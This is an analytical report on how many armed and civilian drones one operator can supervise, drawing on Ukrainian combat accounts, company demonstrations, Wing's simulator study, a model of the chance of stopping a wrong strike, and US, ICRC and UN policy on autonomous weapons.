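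Lasar's Group is a Ukrainian unit whose drone crews work along the whole front, according to LB.ua (2026). Its heavy bombers may fly 35 to 60 kilometres to a target, which takes over 25 minutes each way, and a mass raid would normally need one pilot per bomber. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported in August 2026 that route-planning software lets the unit assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

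The pilot therefore has five bombers in the air but attacks with one at a time. Suppose each strike takes four minutes of the pilot's attention and each bomber spends 50 minutes in transit. Five strikes take 20 minutes of a 54-minute cycle, so the pilot is busy 37% of the time. The basic fan-out equation gives a maximum of 50/4 + 1, or about 13 bombers, but the pilot could handle that many only if they arrived at perfectly regular intervals. With five, the pilot has time to spare when a strike takes longer than planned or two bombers arrive together.

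Spacing out the arrivals has the same effect as a cap on simultaneous strike decisions. The other bombers need little supervision because they are not attacking anything. The main drawback is that the pilot has to make sense of a new place before each strike.

It can be even easier for one operator to run several reconnaissance drones. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering told the defence outlet Oboronka, cited by Euromaidan Press, that its modules let a small Mavic quadcopter fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the pilot only turns the camera. But someone still has to look at the images, and an operator watching several feeds at once faces the same problem as the people who searched four videos in the laboratory. Sine's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, says reconnaissance makes up 70% to 80% of current demand for autonomy.

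Automation does not always reduce the number of people needed. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, warned in the same report that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more personnel.

### Swarmer's small swarms

Swarmer's software automates more of the attack. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times. In combat, he usually flew three drones, one to search and two to drop bombs, and other units had flown eight at once. The company had tested the software with 25 drones and was preparing to test it with 100. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, it designed the software to manage up to 690.

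The crew has three members: an operator, a planner and a navigator. Cherevko reports that a conventional setup needs nine people. If both figures refer to the usual three drones, Swarmer has reduced the number of people per drone from three to one. With eight drones, the same crew would have fewer than three drones per person.

Reports differ on when the operator approves a strike. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces the Journal's wording, which says the operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted", where "it" is an enemy position. This could mean that the operator orders the attack after the drones find something, or that the operator tells them beforehand to attack what they find, which would leave the choice of target to the software.

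Other accounts suggest that the first reading is probably right and Swarmer's drones strike with a human in the loop. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes the operator ordering strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. They help develop Swarmer's systems, so they know how the software works but also have an interest in reassuring buyers.

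One approval can cover a long attack, though. Each bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs, so a single order could release 50 along a trench. The drones decide which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery power and remaining munitions, and they continue until they detect that the target has been destroyed. If soldiers in the trench try to surrender after the first few bombs, the drones need no further approval to keep attacking, so the operator has to notice the surrender and abort the attack.

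The abort order may be slow to reach the swarm. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to limit the effect of jamming. If that limit also applies to abort orders, and the transmissions come at fixed times, an order would wait 30 seconds on average and a minute at most. A pilot in Lasar's Group who is lining up one bomber's strike can presumably abort immediately by not releasing the bomb.

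Cost and limited radio capacity also keep these swarms small. Cherevko reports that swarm drones cost more than ordinary ones, and that at one stage they exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. Chulyk estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night attack drone with software that locks onto a target costs about $700. At those prices, a swarm drone has to do the work of three or four cheaper ones to pay for itself, unless pilots are the scarcer resource. Two competing companies each recommend the approach they sell. Sine Engineering argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. The Fourth Law prefers to add target lock to cheap drones and says this makes them two to four times more effective.

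### Large attacks that are not swarms

The much larger numbers in reports of mass attacks rarely show how many drones one person can supervise. Russia mixes its Shahed attack drones with Gerbera decoys and varies their routes and altitudes so that Ukrainian air defences waste time and ammunition. Militarnyi notes that some decoys may also relay communications, which could be a step towards a true swarm. But a Shahed raid is still a salvo planned before launch, so dividing the number of drones by the number of people on duty would not give a supervision ratio.

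On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb launched 117 small attack drones at Russian bomber bases from positions deep inside Russia. Militarnyi points out that the drones did not act as a group, so this was not a swarm attack either. The outlet attributes the operation's success to 18 months of preparation.

Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes the Jiutian, a ten-tonne "mothership" that China is developing to release 100 smaller drones at high altitude. That number is the aircraft's capacity, and it doesn't show how many people would control the drones. They could each have a pilot, follow fixed routes or work as a swarm under one person.

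### American and Israeli demonstrations

Companies choose the conditions for their own demonstrations and usually publish little about the operator. Shield AI's June 2026 test in Oklahoma, in which a V-BAT relayed orders to Hornet attack drones, is typical. InternetUA reports that the team loaded only a general mission plan before launch. As new information arrived during the flight, the company's Hivemind software recalculated routes and reassigned targets among the drones without human intervention.

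The report leaves out the number of drones, the number of people watching and whether anyone had to approve a strike. These details matter because an earlier approval may no longer be sound when a target is reassigned from one drone to another. The second drone may aim at the same vehicle but arrive several minutes later, when other people are standing beside it. Shield AI's developers predict that the old ratio of one operator to one drone will disappear once such software is common, but the test as reported does not establish a new ratio.

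In Auterion's demonstration in Maryland, one operator sent five quadcopters at an old tank. The operator made a real decision about the target, but there was only one target and it was stationary. Attacking five separate vehicles would have required five such decisions.

Aeronautics, an Israeli manufacturer, says it has flown several of its Orbiter drones with one operator at one ground station, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. Defence Blog's *Israel’s Aeronautics solves the operator shortage problem* adds that this reduces how often crews have to hand over control during a mission. The largest model, the Orbiter 4, can fly for 24 hours, much longer than a person can stay alert, so round-the-clock flights would still need several operators working in shifts, even with only one at the controls at a time.

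The US military's Drone Dominance Program is also working with the Ukrainian firm Swarmer and the US company Powerus on swarms that a single operator can control, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Partners with Ukrainian Firm for AI-Driven Drone Swarm Technology* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI risks. Drake, who favours this kind of control, describes a package of four drones for one target, close to Swarmer's usual three. One drone finds the target, another confirms it, a third strikes and the fourth jams or acts as a decoy. The operator's job would include authorising each engagement.

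### Delivery drones: up to 96 aircraft and no targets

Civil delivery companies can assign far more drones to each person. One of them, Wing, worked with Oregon State University to test its pilots on its own simulator. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports results from six pilots, excluding a seventh because the simulator had the wrong settings.

Each pilot did two hour-long sessions covering an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the first, they supervised about 30 drones in flight, from either 10 or 24 launch sites. In the second, they supervised an average of 76 and at most 96, always from 24 sites. The average in the second session was about 90 in one week of the study and 62 in the other, for no known reason. The area and the number of drones were larger than in the pilots' normal work.

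The drones flew and made deliveries by themselves. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft on one screen and followed the drones and the weather on another. During each session, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two more did, and then the weather turned bad. The pilots were supposed to leave the system running when the aircraft appeared and pause it for the weather. Pausing it stopped further drones from taking off.

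Wearable sensors supplied data for estimating workload, as they had in OFFSET, but this time they included eye trackers. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between 30 and 76 drones. The pilots looked most at the display of crewed aircraft, so a large part of their work depended on traffic that did not change with the number of drones Wing flew.

Before the test, the researchers had predicted workload with the formula

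w = a(1 + r ln n)

where n is the number of drones, a is the workload of monitoring one, and r sets how quickly workload grows. They set r at 0.5, partly from experience in OFFSET. Going from 30 drones to 76 then raises the workload of monitoring by only 17%, because a person scanning a display doesn't spend equal time on every symbol. If each drone added the same amount of work, as one standard modelling tool assumes, workload would rise by about 150%.

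Even the formula that gave lower estimates predicted more workload than the sensors measured. The full model, which also accounted for the aircraft and the weather, gave average scores of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger one, where 60 counts as overload. The pilots may have found the job easier than the model assumed, or the sensors may have missed some of their effort.

Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that these "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. They tested only six pilots, so they could have found no significant difference even if a real one existed. All the pilots supervised the larger fleet second, so practice may have offset some of the extra difficulty. The researchers also chose conditions that they expected to have little effect, and left for a later study the factors likely to cause trouble.

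The pilots' situation awareness was "good to very good", but the test was lenient. For one question, pilots had to name the aircraft that was behaving most erratically, and when no aircraft posed a threat, any aircraft on the screen counted as correct. For two others, they had to say whether they expected the system's status or operability to change soon. The right answer was nearly always "no", so a pilot who said "no" every time would have scored well on those two questions.

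More worryingly, pilots often took some time to notice a new weather report, even though the researchers had told them roughly when to expect it. The bad weather appeared a little over two minutes into a ten-minute period, on average. A few pilots had still not paused the system when the researchers questioned them at four and a half minutes and again at eight. They probably missed the weather information, even though they had only one decision to make for the whole fleet and no queue of alerts competing for their attention.

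Wing's pilots could supervise so many aircraft because they didn't have to judge what any of them detected. Supervising armed drones would add a decision for every possible target. If each of the 76 drones sent an alert every ten minutes, as in the forty-drone example, 7.6 alerts would arrive every minute. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them would take about two and a half people working without a break.

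### Actual ratios and missing error counts

In the table, "not reported" means that the accounts described above do not give the information.

| System | Type of evidence | Drones per operator | Who picks the target | Who approves the strike | What the operator sees | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Combat use, government account | Several | Operator marks a delivery area | No strike | All drones on one screen | Not reported |
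| Lasar's Group | Combat use, press report | Up to 5 | Not reported | Pilot lines up each strike | Not reported | Not reported |
| Swarmer | Combat use, officer's and company's accounts | Usually 3, up to 8 | Drones search the operator's chosen zone | Operator, probably after seeing the target | Video with marked targets | Planner and navigator |
| Swarmer tests | Company claim | Up to 25 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
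| Sine Engineering | Company claim | Several | No target | No strike | Camera pictures | Not reported |
| Shield AI, Oklahoma | Demonstration | Not reported | Software reassigns targets in flight | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Auterion, Maryland | Demonstration | 5 | Operator | Operator, once for all five | Lead drone's picture | Not reported |
| Aeronautics | Demonstration, company account | Several | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
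| Wing | Simulator study | Average 76, up to 96 | No target | No strike | Maps of drones and aircraft, weather | Staff at launch sites in normal work |

The highest ratio from combat in the table is eight armed drones to one operator, and three to five is more usual. Those figures are close to the limit of four or five vehicles that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues found in simulator studies where a person had to approve the software's proposals. This may be partly a coincidence, because price, radio capacity and the size of the target could limit the number of drones before the operator's attention does. For example, Swarmer's officer may fly three drones simply because two bombers are enough for a trench.

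In systems with many more drones per operator, such as OFFSET and drone delivery, the operator does not have to judge targets from pictures. In OFFSET, software read printed tags instead. These accounts contain no good evidence that one person has properly checked the targets of dozens of armed drones in combat.

There is even less evidence on how often operators get targets wrong. Fink and Westlake report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they don't say how many involved more than one drone, how often an operator refused a target or how many strikes hit the wrong one. The published total would be the same even if one mission in 1,000, or more than 100 in all, had killed the wrong people. They acknowledge that a drone that navigates perfectly but hits the wrong target has failed, and that there may be little chance to correct bad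 intelligence once communications start to break down.

Armed forces prefer to publish their successes, such as the doubling of deliveries or the $14 billion of enemy equipment that LB.ua says Lasar's Group had destroyed by April 2026. The enemy is more likely to report their failures. *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* (Safronov, 2026), published by a Ukrainian outlet, reports that a Russian unit launched about 100 Lancet attack drones on one part of the front and hit three targets. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether the rest were jammed, were shot down or dived at decoys that an operator had mistaken for real equipment.

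Some of the missing data would be hard to collect, because a crew often can't inspect a trench in enemy territory after bombing it. But a unit could count the targets its software proposed, the targets operators refused and the strikes they aborted. If crews keep the video with the marked targets, a reviewer who doesn't know the operator's decisions could check a sample and estimate how many wrong targets the operator approved.

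## When supervision is only nominal: tests, rules and responsibility

Armed forces often say that a person supervises their drones, but they rarely publish enough to show whether that person could stop a mistake. Supervision is nominal when someone is officially assigned to it but could rarely change what the system does. The ways supervision fails suggest a fairly simple test for whether it is nominal.

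### The chance of stopping a wrong strike

Suppose a drone under management by exception has chosen the wrong target. To stop the strike, the operator needs evidence that shows the mistake, has to review it in time and has to recognise the error. The stop order then has to reach the drone. The chance of stopping the strike is the product of these four chances:

P(stop) = P(evidence arrives) × P(reviewed in time) × P(error recognised) × P(order gets through)

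In the queue example with 20 drones, the operator finished 63% of reviews in time. With invented figures of 0.9 for each radio message and 0.7 for the catch rate,

0.9 × 0.63 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36

The operator would stop about 36% of wrong strikes. With ten drones the figure would be 42%, and with forty it would be 16%.

The product of the four chances can't be higher than the lowest of them, so improving one of the others has a limited effect. An operator who recognised every error would still stop only 51% of the wrong strikes. If all four chances were equal, each would have to be above 97% for the operator to stop 90%.

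"Evidence arrives" has to mean that the operator receives the evidence that matters, which takes more than a working radio. That evidence has not arrived if a thumbnail shows a military truck but leaves out the children beside it.

With the same figures, a wrong strike is much less likely under management by consent. It happens only if the request arrives, the operator reviews it in time but misses the error, and the approval gets through. If requests expire after 20 seconds, and all the missing evidence is due to lost requests, the chance is 0.9 × 0.63 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 15%, compared with 64% under management by exception. The drawback is that 49% of correct strikes would not happen either, even if the operator approved every correct request reviewed in time.

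### When one problem lowers several chances

The four chances depend on one another. A burst of alerts can crowd the radio link and lengthen the queue, and the operator may then only glance at each picture. Jamming can block both the evidence and the stop order. In this invented example, half of the wrong targets come up in quiet periods and half in busy ones.

| | Quiet periods | Busy periods | Average |
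|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Operator reviews it in time | 90% | 36% | 63% |
| Operator recognises the error | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Stop order gets through | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Wrong strikes stopped | 73% | 13% | 43% |

Multiplying the four averages gives 36% again, but the operator stops 43% of the wrong strikes because the good conditions tend to occur together. Supervision is much weaker in busy periods, when the operator stops about one wrong strike in eight. If an enemy used decoys and jamming so that three-quarters of the wrong targets came up in busy periods, the overall share stopped would fall to 28%.

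### Measuring the four chances with planted errors

An exercise with planted errors could measure all four chances. With the weapons disabled, evaluators would make the software on some drones mislabel objects and record what happened to each error. They would have to plant the errors on the drones, because false alerts added directly to the operator's display would skip the radio link.

For each error, the evaluators would record whether the evidence reached the display, whether the operator finished reviewing it in time, whether the operator refused the strike, and whether the drone received the stop order before the veto window closed. With 200 planted errors and the chances in the first example, the evidence would reach the display for 180. The operator would review 113 of those in time and recognise 79 as errors, and the drones would receive 71 stop orders in time. Each chance is a share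 of the cases that passed the previous step, so multiplying the chances gives the correct total even if the steps depend on one another.

The result, 71 out of 200, has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If planted errors made up 5% of the alerts from 20 drones, the test would take about 33 hours to include 200 of them. Some of those hours should include jamming, bursts of alerts and the end of a long shift, and evaluators should report the results for each condition separately. They should also count how many correct strikes the operator refuses, because an operator who refused every strike would appear to recognise every error.

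The test doesn't establish how low a figure makes supervision nominal. An operator who stops 13% of wrong strikes has very little control. Stopping 36% prevents some deaths, but it doesn't justify a promise that "a human can stop any strike". Commanders could set the minimum before the exercise, when they don't yet know whether their system will pass.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept the requirement that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules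 of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. The word "appropriate" allows for different kinds of weapons, but a commander could call an operator's supervision appropriate whether that operator has five drones or fifty.

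The requirements may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to them within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in July. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A commander could therefore stop requiring human approval without changing the weapon.

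*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. But an operator with full authority to stop a strike may still be unable to stop it, for example if the veto arrives two seconds late.

### The Red Cross position

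The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty with stricter rules. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes that users be able, "to the maximum extent feasible", to supervise an autonomous weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or disable itself. The treaty would also limit the weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and confine its use to places without civilians. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

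An army could use the word "feasible" to weaken the rule by arguing that nobody can supervise forty drones effectively. The ICRC's reading of existing law partly answers this argument. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. On the ICRC's reading, if a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and another weapon or method would feasibly allow intervention, the attacker may have to use that instead. For a swarm, that could mean flying fewer drones per operator or requiring approval for each strike.

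A further problem with swarms is that their behaviour can emerge from interactions between the drones, which makes it hard to predict. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm that uses machine learning, and concludes that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore illegal. Giving an operator a stop button would not solve this, because it would not make the swarm more predictable.

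### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), worked on elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

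Several of the draft's measures relate to the four chances. Under the draft, states should limit the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously, which could give the operator more time for each. They should also provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which could help the operator recognise errors. Finally, they should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" would let a state use a self-destruct timer instead of a reliable stop order.

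In its September 2026 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the measures on human control in a later draft, including assurances that only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission. The ICRC similarly warned in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the level of detail in this part "must not be lost".

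The experts adopted their final report a few days later. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that the report still affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening the text. It no longer refers to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Some of these deletions affect supervision directly, because an operator is less likely to recognise an error by software that nobody can predict or explain.

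The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

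*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the last night. At about two in the morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

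The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### No limit on drones per operator

None of the US directive, the ICRC's proposals and the UN draft sets a maximum number of drones per operator or a minimum time for reviewing a strike. The ICRC's proposals and the UN draft come closest by limiting the number of engagements, but they give no figure. Such a limit also wouldn't control the pace of strikes, because forty drones limited to one strike each could still all strike in the same minute.

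Weapons treaties can set numerical limits. The ICRC notes that the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target. A 1907 convention offers a precedent for a lost-link rule, since it required certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

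A fixed ratio of drones to operators would be a crude rule, though, because five drones over a crowded town could overload an operator more than twenty over an empty sea. A minimum review time would not help if several reviews were due at once, or if the picture was too poor to show the mistake. A rule that required operators to have a minimum chance of stopping a wrong strike, measured in realistic conditions, would cover all these problems, and armies could meet it in different ways.

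The definitions leave a more basic gap, because nominal approval could exempt a swarm from the rules meant to preserve human control. Both the ICRC and the UN draft define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. A swarm under management by exception fits this definition when it strikes without approval. If an operator has to approve each strike, the swarm probably falls outside the definition, even if the operator approves every target label after a one-second glance.

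### Whether approval of each strike is the right measure

Campaigners for a treaty argue that a human's presence is not enough. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that meaningful responsibility and accountability require meaningful human control. The Patriot incidents support this concern. Both batteries that shot down friendly aircraft had human supervisors, so they would have passed a test that required only human supervision.

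Governments that oppose new restrictions emphasise that people control a weapon in ways other than approving each strike. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the experts' report should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Commanders can decide where the drones fly and what they may attack, test the software beforehand, and set rules of engagement. On this view, approval of each strike is the wrong measure of human control, because much of that control comes before launch.

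This argument has considerable force, because

wrong strikes = wrong targets chosen × (1 − P(stop))

In the example with 20 drones, the software chooses about ten wrong targets an hour. An operator who stops 36% of these strikes lets about six through. If the commander sends the drones to an area where they choose only one wrong target an hour, the same operator lets through fewer than one an hour on average. In the original area, an operator who stops 90% of the wrong strikes would let through about one an hour, so careful planning can prevent as many wrong strikes as an excellent supervisor.

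The ICRC also treats planning as central. It wants autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status is unlikely to change before the strike. A weapon that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons now operate only where civilians are absent, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

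But planning can't account for every change after launch. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A plan that allowed attacks on the bus would still allow them after the soldiers had left. A mistake in a plan can also affect every drone that follows it, whereas an operator's mistake about one picture usually affects one strike.

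Existing law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so the ICRC concludes that instructions given in advance are not sufficient by themselves. This requirement leaves a loophole because mistakes are less likely to become apparent to an overloaded operator, so adding drones could reduce the number of attacks that the operator is obliged to cancel. The duty to choose a feasible method that allows intervention partly closes this loophole, if commanders apply it when deciding how many drones to assign.

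Those who defend control through planning should therefore have to show that it works. They could measure how often the drones choose wrong targets in conditions like those of the planned operation, including with decoys and unexpected civilians. If that rate is low enough, weak supervision may be acceptable, as with a missile defence over an empty sea. But the commander should then present the plan as the main safeguard and not claim that the operator would catch its mistakes.

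### Who answers for a strike the operator could not have stopped

The UN experts' 2025 draft says that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain accountable for their decisions. This rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which person should answer for a particular strike.

The operator is easy to blame. A log might show that an alert appeared on the screen, that 20 seconds passed and that nobody vetoed the strike. Without a record of the other alerts in the queue, an investigator could mistake a lack of time for carelessness. The four chances are a better way to trace the failure.

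| Why the operator did not stop the strike | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The evidence did not arrive or did not show the mistake | The designers and the officials who approved the system |
| The operator had no time to review it | The commander who set the number of drones and let them strike without approval |
| The operator had time and a clear picture but missed the error | The operator, and whoever was in charge of training |
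| The stop order did not reach the drone | Whoever chose the lost-link rule |

Often several people will share responsibility. For example, if a commander assigned forty drones to one operator because of a manufacturer's claim about workload, the official who accepted that claim without testing it would also be partly responsible. An operator who could not have stopped the strike may still be at fault for an earlier decision, such as choosing the search area.

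The ICRC's paper leaves out accountability, but its view of when an attack begins suggests that the commander is responsible. It argues that an autonomous attack starts when a person activates the weapon, because nobody needs to intervene after that. Whoever decides to activate it must therefore judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. On that reading, the commander cannot excuse a wrong strike by pointing out that the operator had a veto, especially if the commander knew the veto would rarely work.

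Moral responsibility does not always lead to criminal liability. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a commander who overloads an operator may be reckless or just badly informed. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It may have been fair to clear the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but the decision to operate the battery without its main communications equipment still needs an explanation.

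Measuring the four chances would make some of these cases clearer. A commander who has seen that the operator stops only 36% of wrong strikes can no longer say that nobody knew. This also gives armed forces a reason not to run the exercise, since everyone can plead ignorance about an untested system. A rule that no armed swarm may fly without a recent test result would remove that excuse.
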